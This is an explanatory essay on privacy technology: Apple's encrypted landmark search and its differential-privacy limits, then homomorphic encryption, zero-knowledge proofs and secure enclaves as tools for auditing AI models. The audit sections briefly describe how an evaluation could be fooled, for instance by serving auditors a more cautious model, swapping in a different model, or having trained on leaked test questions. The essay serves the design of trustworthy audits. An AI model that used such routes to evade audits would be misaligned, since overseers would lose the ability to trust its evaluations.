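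The relay is essential to this design because random decoys fail when a server can link repeated queries, as Isozaki and colleagues show. If a phone asks for cluster 7 with decoys 3 and 19, and later repeats the query with decoys 5 and 12, only cluster 7 appears both times. Wally therefore assumes that Apple and the relay operator don't pool their records. Asi and colleagues argue that anonymisation services have a strong commercial reason not to collude, because many other applications depend on their trustworthiness.

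Reusing evaluation keys would also reveal which queries came from the same phone, so the phone generates new keys for every query and sends them with it. These keys make up most of the request, even though the search needs only two. Kun's largest example has 40 GiB of keys, which a phone couldn't upload with every query, so Wally's form of anonymity depends on the computation being shallow.

### What ε = 0.8 promises

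Differential privacy limits what the server can still learn, and Apple's article gives the limit as ε = 0.8 for each user's photo library. This means that changing one user's queries can make any pattern of cluster requests at most e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as likely, apart from a small allowance, δ. For example, if someone with access to the server's records thinks there is a 10% chance that a user has photographed a particular landmark, the records could raise that estimate to at most about 20%, leaving δ aside.

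Apple's 2024 article gives δ as 10⁻⁶, while its 2025 slides give 10⁻⁹ with the same ε. If we loosely read δ as the chance that the limit fails for a given user, then among a billion users it would fail for about a thousand at 10⁻⁶ and about one at 10⁻⁹.

Asi and colleagues evaluate a stricter setting, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 2⁻²⁶ (about 1.5 in 100 million). But their guarantee covers one epoch, which lasted between a few seconds and six minutes in their tests, and it weakens as a phone takes part in more epochs. With the simplest accounting method, the ε values add up, so eight epochs at 0.1 would reach 0.8, though better methods give a slower increase. Apple does not say how many epochs its figure for a whole photo library covers, so the deployed system could provide weaker or stronger privacy than the one in the paper.

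### Speed, accuracy and scale

Asi and colleagues compare Wally with Tiptoe and with Pacmann, a newer system that also hides the cluster completely. The accuracy score in the table would be 1 if the right answer always came first and 0.5 if it always came second.

| System | Queries per second | Traffic per query | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiptoe (simulated) | 909 | 17.4 MB | 0.11 |
| Wally, searching 1 cluster | 25,974 | 0.56 MB | 0.12 |
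| Wally, searching 3 clusters | 9,881 | 1.7 MB | 0.16 |
| Wally, searching 5 clusters | 6,667 | 2.6 MB | 0.18 |
| Pacmann | 34,482 | 61.6 MB | 0.26 |

These results come from a benchmark rather than production traffic. The database held 3.2 million passages of text instead of landmarks, and the researchers timed one query on one core, then multiplied the rate to estimate what 10,000 cores would handle. The comparison with Tiptoe is still informative because both estimates assume the same number of cores.

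In this test Wally met Apple's limits on speed and traffic only when it searched a single cluster, which was also its least accurate setting. *Amora* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this inaccuracy as a basic weakness of searching by cluster, because the best match may lie in a cluster that the client never opens. Amora and Pacmann instead let the client move through a network of neighbouring entries, using private information retrieval at each step. Pacmann needs 614 MB of storage on the client, far above Apple's limit. Amora cuts Pacmann's traffic during searches by 93–99%, so the overhead of hiding the cluster completely may be falling.

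Searching by cluster makes very large databases manageable. Isozaki and colleagues searched 1.39 billion image embeddings with a server that scored at most about 110,000 entries per query. Each query took about 6 seconds on one GPU, not counting network time or decryption, and the correct image was among the top ten results 90% of the time.

Evidence of Apple's scale is much less detailed. In March 2025 Rishi and Mughees described homomorphic encryption as serving "several features running on over a billion devices". The slides name caller identification, business information in Mail and Enhanced Visual Search. Because the figure covers several features, it doesn't show how many people search for landmarks or how many queries the servers receive. The landmark feature probably still accounts for a lot of traffic, because Apple turned it on for everyone.

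### On by default

Few people noticed the feature at first. It probably arrived with iOS 18.1 on 28 October 2024, according to an article in The Register excerpted in beSpacific's *Apple auto-opts everyone into having their photos analyzed by AI for landmarks*. In late December the software developer Jeff Johnson found the setting already switched on and objected publicly. He argued that people own their data as well as having an interest in keeping it secret, so Apple would need their permission even if the encryption were perfect. He did not claim that Apple could read anyone's photos.

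The cryptographer Matthew Green had a more technical complaint. He wanted to study the design and work out how much it leaked, but he discovered the feature only after it had become active, when he was on holiday and had taken about 400 new photos of recognisable places. He wrote that "this is not how you launch a privacy-preserving product", at least if your intentions are good. In Pixel Envy's *Apple Photos’ ‘Enhanced Visual Search’ Matches Possible Landmarks Remotely*, Nick Heer argued that Apple had protected privacy in nearly every way, but that poor documentation and the default setting made the feature hard to trust.

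Apple defends the feature by pointing to its design. Its support page, *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos*, states that Apple uses requests only for the search, doesn't store them after returning the results, and can't link them to an account or device. The page also explains how to turn the feature off. 9to5Mac's *How Enhanced Visual Search on iPhone upgrades the Photos app* reported that Apple saw this setting mainly as a way to save mobile data, which suggests that the company didn't regard it as a privacy choice.

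An anonymous reader of Schneier on Security suggested in January 2025 that Wally might explain the default, because each user's privacy depends on many others taking part, and fewer people use a feature they have to turn on. This is plausible, since each phone has to send more fake queries when there are fewer participants. But Asi and colleagues also tested batches of 100,000 users, and photo labels aren't urgent, so Apple could have used smaller batches collected over longer epochs. Phones would have had to stay online for longer, and might have sent more fake queries, but the protocol would still have worked.

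### What outsiders can check

Apple has published the code for the server's homomorphic encryption and for the cryptographic library on its devices, and Rishi and Mughees describe both as auditable. The embedding's privacy depends mainly on the phone, because if the phone encrypts correctly and never sends the secret key, Apple can't read the embedding whatever software its servers run. Researchers can inspect the published code and test whether the phone behaves as described.

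The protection of the cluster number is harder to verify. Asi and colleagues list the parts of Wally that Apple released, which are the encryption scheme, the dot products and the private retrieval of records. The list does not include the generation or timing of fake queries. The protection also depends on how many phones take part in each epoch and on whether the relay operator withholds its records from Apple, and an outsider can observe neither.

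Outsiders also can't see what Apple compares the photos with. A commenter quoted on Michael Tsai's blog imagined a government ordering Apple to add other images to the landmark index and to put a hidden flag in the reply whenever a photo matched one. The server couldn't detect a match, so Apple would also have to change the phone's software to report it. Researchers might notice that change, but the encryption wouldn't expose the altered index.

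## Running language models under encryption, and what an audit would need

Apple's server computes one round of dot products and leaves the rest to the phone, but a server that runs a language model has to compute many layers in sequence. Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, and each one starts from the previous layer's output. The server runs all 32 for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model generates.

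### What a transformer adds

Nearly all language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention compares the current token with earlier ones and mixes in information from the most relevant ones. A feed-forward network then multiplies the result by large tables of weights, with a non-linear function in between.

Much of running a language model under encryption consists of multiplying encrypted numbers by unencrypted ones, which Apple's server already does. But attention compares encrypted tokens with each other, so the server must also multiply ciphertexts together, which is far slower.

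Attention also uses softmax, which turns the comparison scores into proportions that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. CKKS allows only addition and multiplication, so the server replaces the exponential with a polynomial. A short one is 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6. At x = 1 it gives 2.67, close to the correct 2.72, but at x = 5 it gives 39 instead of 148. Engineers can choose polynomials that spread the error evenly over a range, but a wider range still needs a higher degree, and so more multiplications in a row.

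The numbers inside a language model span an awkwardly wide range because a few are far larger than the rest. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) shrinks these outliers without retraining the model. The method puts extra tokens in front of the prompt and rotates the model's internal coordinates so that one large number becomes several moderate ones. For example, rotating the point (100, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (71, 71). The main part of the paper's softmax still has a depth of 8, and the step that makes the proportions add up to 1 needs a polynomial of degree 128.

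No practical choice of parameters leaves enough room for the noise of 32 such layers, so the server has to bootstrap repeatedly. In Park and colleagues' design, it bootstraps twice in each layer before it compares any tokens.

### From 33 seconds a token to 0.6

Park and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on eight RTX 4090 gaming GPUs. Their system accepts prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, but the user encrypts only the last 128 and the server reads the rest. That could suit an auditor, who might leave standard instructions readable and encrypt only the question. Processing the prompt takes 85 seconds, and generating each token of the answer takes 33 seconds.

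Both times are estimates. The researchers timed one layer, which took about one second per output token, and multiplied by 32. They left out the final step of choosing the next token from the model's scores. Going from four GPUs to eight shortened the time per output token by only 13%, so more hardware would not have helped much.

Belfort, a company that grew out of a cryptography laboratory in Leuven, released a complete system called Bel-0 on 30 November 2026. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly larger and newer Meta model, on eight Nvidia B200 data-centre GPUs. It starts answering within five seconds, according to *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026). It then takes about 0.6 seconds per token (1.7 tokens per second), according to Belfort's *Current limitations*. That is about 56 times faster than Park and colleagues' estimate, though a B200 is far more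 powerful than a gaming GPU.

A request to Bel-0 can have at most 513 tokens, including the answer, and the prompt can use at most 128 of them. The server keeps encrypted intermediate results for every token in GPU memory, so longer text needs more memory and computation at each step. The server handles only one request at a time.

All users of the preview share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed that generates it. Anyone who obtains a ciphertext can therefore decrypt it, so the company tells people to enter only test data. Belfort chose a shared key because each secret key needs its own evaluation keys of about 45 GB, close to the 40 GiB in Kun's largest example. The system also works with individual keys, and testers have used their own. Belfort plans to serve several users at once in 2027 and is aiming for models of 27 and 70 billion weights after that.

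### Who holds the key

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) divides the controlled sharing of information into five problems: computing on inputs without reading them, keeping the output from giving the inputs away, verifying that the result came from the right inputs, verifying that it came from the agreed computation, and settling who can change the rules. Homomorphic encryption solves only the first, and which side it protects depends on who holds the secret key.

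Suppose an auditor wants to hide test questions from a developer. The auditor keeps the secret key and sends encrypted questions, and the developer runs its model on them with the weights in plaintext. The weights never leave the developer's servers, and the auditor learns only the answers, as an ordinary customer would. The developer sees neither the questions nor the answers, so it can't train on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions.

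Edge, the iPhone and Bel-0 all divide the work this way. Storing keys would be easier for an audit than for a consumer product, since ten auditors would need only about 450 GB of evaluation keys. But the auditor has no evidence of which model produced the answers. If only auditors send encrypted requests, the developer could answer those requests with a more cautious model.

A developer could instead encrypt its weights under its own key and give them to the auditor, who would run the model on its own computers. The auditor then controls the program and keeps its questions private, but the answers are encrypted under the developer's key. If the developer decrypts the answers, it can read them, can often guess the questions from them, and could lie to the auditor about what they say.

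The auditor could hide each answer by adding a random number before sending it to the developer for decryption, then subtracting that number afterwards. But the developer couldn't tell a hidden answer from a hidden piece of the model, so a dishonest auditor could get it to decrypt all the weights piece by piece. Each side would need proof that the other was following the protocol. The auditor would also need to know that the encrypted weights belong to the model the public uses. Encrypted weights take up many times the memory of plaintext ones, and nearly every multiplication in the model would be between two ciphertexts, which is the slow kind. None of the deployed products encrypts the server's data this way.

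If neither side trusts the other, they can split the key. In the toy scheme with the secret key 37, the auditor could hold 15 and the developer 22. To decrypt (680, 6361), the auditor computes 680 × 15 and the developer 680 × 22, and each keeps the last four digits, 0200 and 4960. Subtracting both from 6361 leaves 1201, which rounds to 12 as before. (In a real scheme, each side also adds some noise so that its contribution doesn't give away its share.)

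The auditor could then encrypt its questions and the developer its weights, and the two could agree to decrypt only the final score. This comes closest to protecting both the questions and the weights. Since homomorphic operations are ordinary arithmetic on the ciphertexts, both sides could run the whole computation and check that their results are identical, though this would double the computing required. The method still needs the extra computation that encrypted weights bring. The server would also have to grade the answers under encryption, which is manageable for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers usually need a second language model as the grader. Either side can also block the result by refusing to decrypt it, and the developer could still have encrypted the wrong model.

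### A thousand questions

In the first arrangement, answering 1,000 short questions with 100 tokens each takes about 16 hours at 1.7 tokens per second. The wait of up to five seconds before each answer begins adds at most another hour and a half.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran the same Llama model in a secure enclave, hardware that isolates a computation from the machine's owner. They had to compress the model to fit and ran it on four processor cores. They also ran it uncompressed and unprotected on one GPU.

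| System | Hardware | Tokens per second | Time for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues (estimate) | 8 RTX 4090 GPUs | 0.03 | 38 days |
| Bel-0 | 8 B200 GPUs | 1.7 | 16 hours |
| Schnabl and colleagues, enclave | 4 processor cores | 1.84 | 15 hours |
| Schnabl and colleagues, unprotected | 1 L40S GPU | 202 | 8 minutes |

Bel-0 needs eight of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs to match four ordinary processor cores. For 100,000 tokens, the enclave run would cost $5.80 and the unprotected run 12 cents. Belfort estimates that several users sharing one B200 could eventually get 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about $36 for 100,000 tokens. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* called homomorphic encryption for transformers "impractical by several orders of magnitude". That still looks roughly right on cost, but an auditor with a fixed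 list of short questions could afford $36 and wait overnight for the answers.

But a long agent task, such as writing 100,000 tokens while working on one piece of software, would need those 16 hours for a single attempt, and Bel-0 couldn't do it because its limit is 513 tokens. The computer that runs the agent's commands also has to read them, so the auditor would have to decrypt each command, run it, and send back the output encrypted.

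Some audits examine a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. The main obstacle is that enough activations would help the auditor reconstruct the weights, much as raw scores would expose Apple's landmark embeddings. Encryption is a smaller obstacle, because Llama 3.1 8B passes on about 131,000 such numbers per token, which would fit in four CKKS ciphertexts, and the auditor has the key to read them. Instead of returning the activations, the server could apply a probe, a dot product that tests them for one property, and return a single number. That adds very little computation, but someone first has to train the probe on unencrypted activations from the same model.

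Retraining is more demanding still. An auditor might fine-tune a model on a small dataset to see whether a dangerous ability comes back. If the data is encrypted, the first update turns the weights into ciphertexts. Every later forward and backward pass then has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts in every layer, and Bel-0 does none of this.

For deeper work, developers negotiate access with people they trust. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes agreements with METR and three other organisations that let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for delays.

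### Proving which model answered

Bel-0 gives no proof of which model answered, and Belfort points out that conventional cloud services don't either. Customers can usually do without that proof, but an audit requires it.

A developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show which weights produced its model's answers without revealing the weights. It would first publish a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights, and then prove that each answer came from them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed a system called zkLLM on Llama-2-7B. The proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate of 18 days for proving a 2,000-token answer from a model nearly twice the size, which assumes a separate proof for every token. In principle, one pass through the model can check all the tokens in a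 finished answer together. If each answer needed only one 388-second proof, 1,000 answers would take about four and a half days.

Proofs are getting faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proving how a model was trained, reports 131 seconds for 512 tokens and a model with 13 billion weights. That time includes only the operations it covers and excludes the commitment to the weights.

All these figures are for computations on plaintext. To combine a proof with homomorphic encryption, the developer would have to prove every operation on the ciphertexts, including the bootstrapping. The 4,000-fold slowdown of Kun's fraud detector gives some idea of how much more computation there would be to prove.

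*Towards Verifiable AI* also describes a check that takes the developer milliseconds. The developer commits to the numbers from a run, then reveals a path through the network for the auditor to verify. The check relies on an assumption about how much activations differ between models, which gives weaker support than cryptography does. The auditor also sees some of the weights in each check.

A cruder option is for the auditor to put a few questions to both the encrypted service and the public product and compare the answers. This reveals those questions to the developer, but it would catch a developer who had swapped in a very different model. It might miss a subtle change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists methods for detecting altered weights from outside as an area that needs more research.

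### Trusting the chip instead

A secure enclave can protect both sides and show which software ran, without homomorphic encryption. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory and signs a hash of the software inside with a secret key the manufacturer built in, so an outsider can check the software before sending any data. The model works on plaintext inside the enclave, and Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at less than 5%.

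Apple and Google both chose hardware isolation for their large models. When an AI request is too demanding for the phone, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, processes it on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple publishes the server software for inspection. Google followed in 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models. Both companies have strong homomorphic encryption teams, so their choice is good evidence that they think the technique is impractical for large models.

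Audits in enclaves have also advanced quickly. In 2024 Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined rehearsed one with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a public set of biology questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours and involved no real secrets. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still described the method as needing large efficiency gains before it could handle frontier models.

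By November, Trask and colleagues had tested a proprietary model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on private questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons and, separately, from Singapore's AI safety institute. The tests ran in an enclave on one Nvidia H100 GPU. Each side checked the signed hash before uploading anything, and code ran only if both had approved it. Because the code may contain trade secrets, each side can hide parts of its own. The hidden parts can call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

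Schnabl and colleagues' enclave also publishes the score in a public log, together with hashes of the model and the test. When a user later talks to the model, a second enclave confirms that this is the model that received the score.

Model size is one limit on using enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that enclaves couldn't span several GPUs, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) argues that running whole inference or fine-tuning jobs inside them is impractical for large models. The November trial used Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, so it doesn't show whether enclaves can handle large ones, though Google's own service suggests that they can with custom hardware.

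The other limit is that enclaves (also called trusted execution environments, or TEEs) have to be trusted, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack them, for example by watching side effects of a computation or tampering with memory. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) argues that enclaves don't remove the conflict between AI and private messaging. Running an audit on enclaves from several makers would make the result harder to fake, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that the secrets could then leak from more places.

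Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider could break the secrecy only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer. In their trial, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, so the secrecy of the questions depended on the chipmakers and on Google not attacking machines in its own data centres. A neutral cloud provider would be safer for the auditor, but the developer would have to send its weights to another company.

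Homomorphic encryption doesn't require this trust in hardware, and it may still be useful in these audits. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable* suggests running the language model in an enclave and reserving homomorphic encryption for small sensitive steps, such as combining scores. Adding encrypted scores requires no multiplication.
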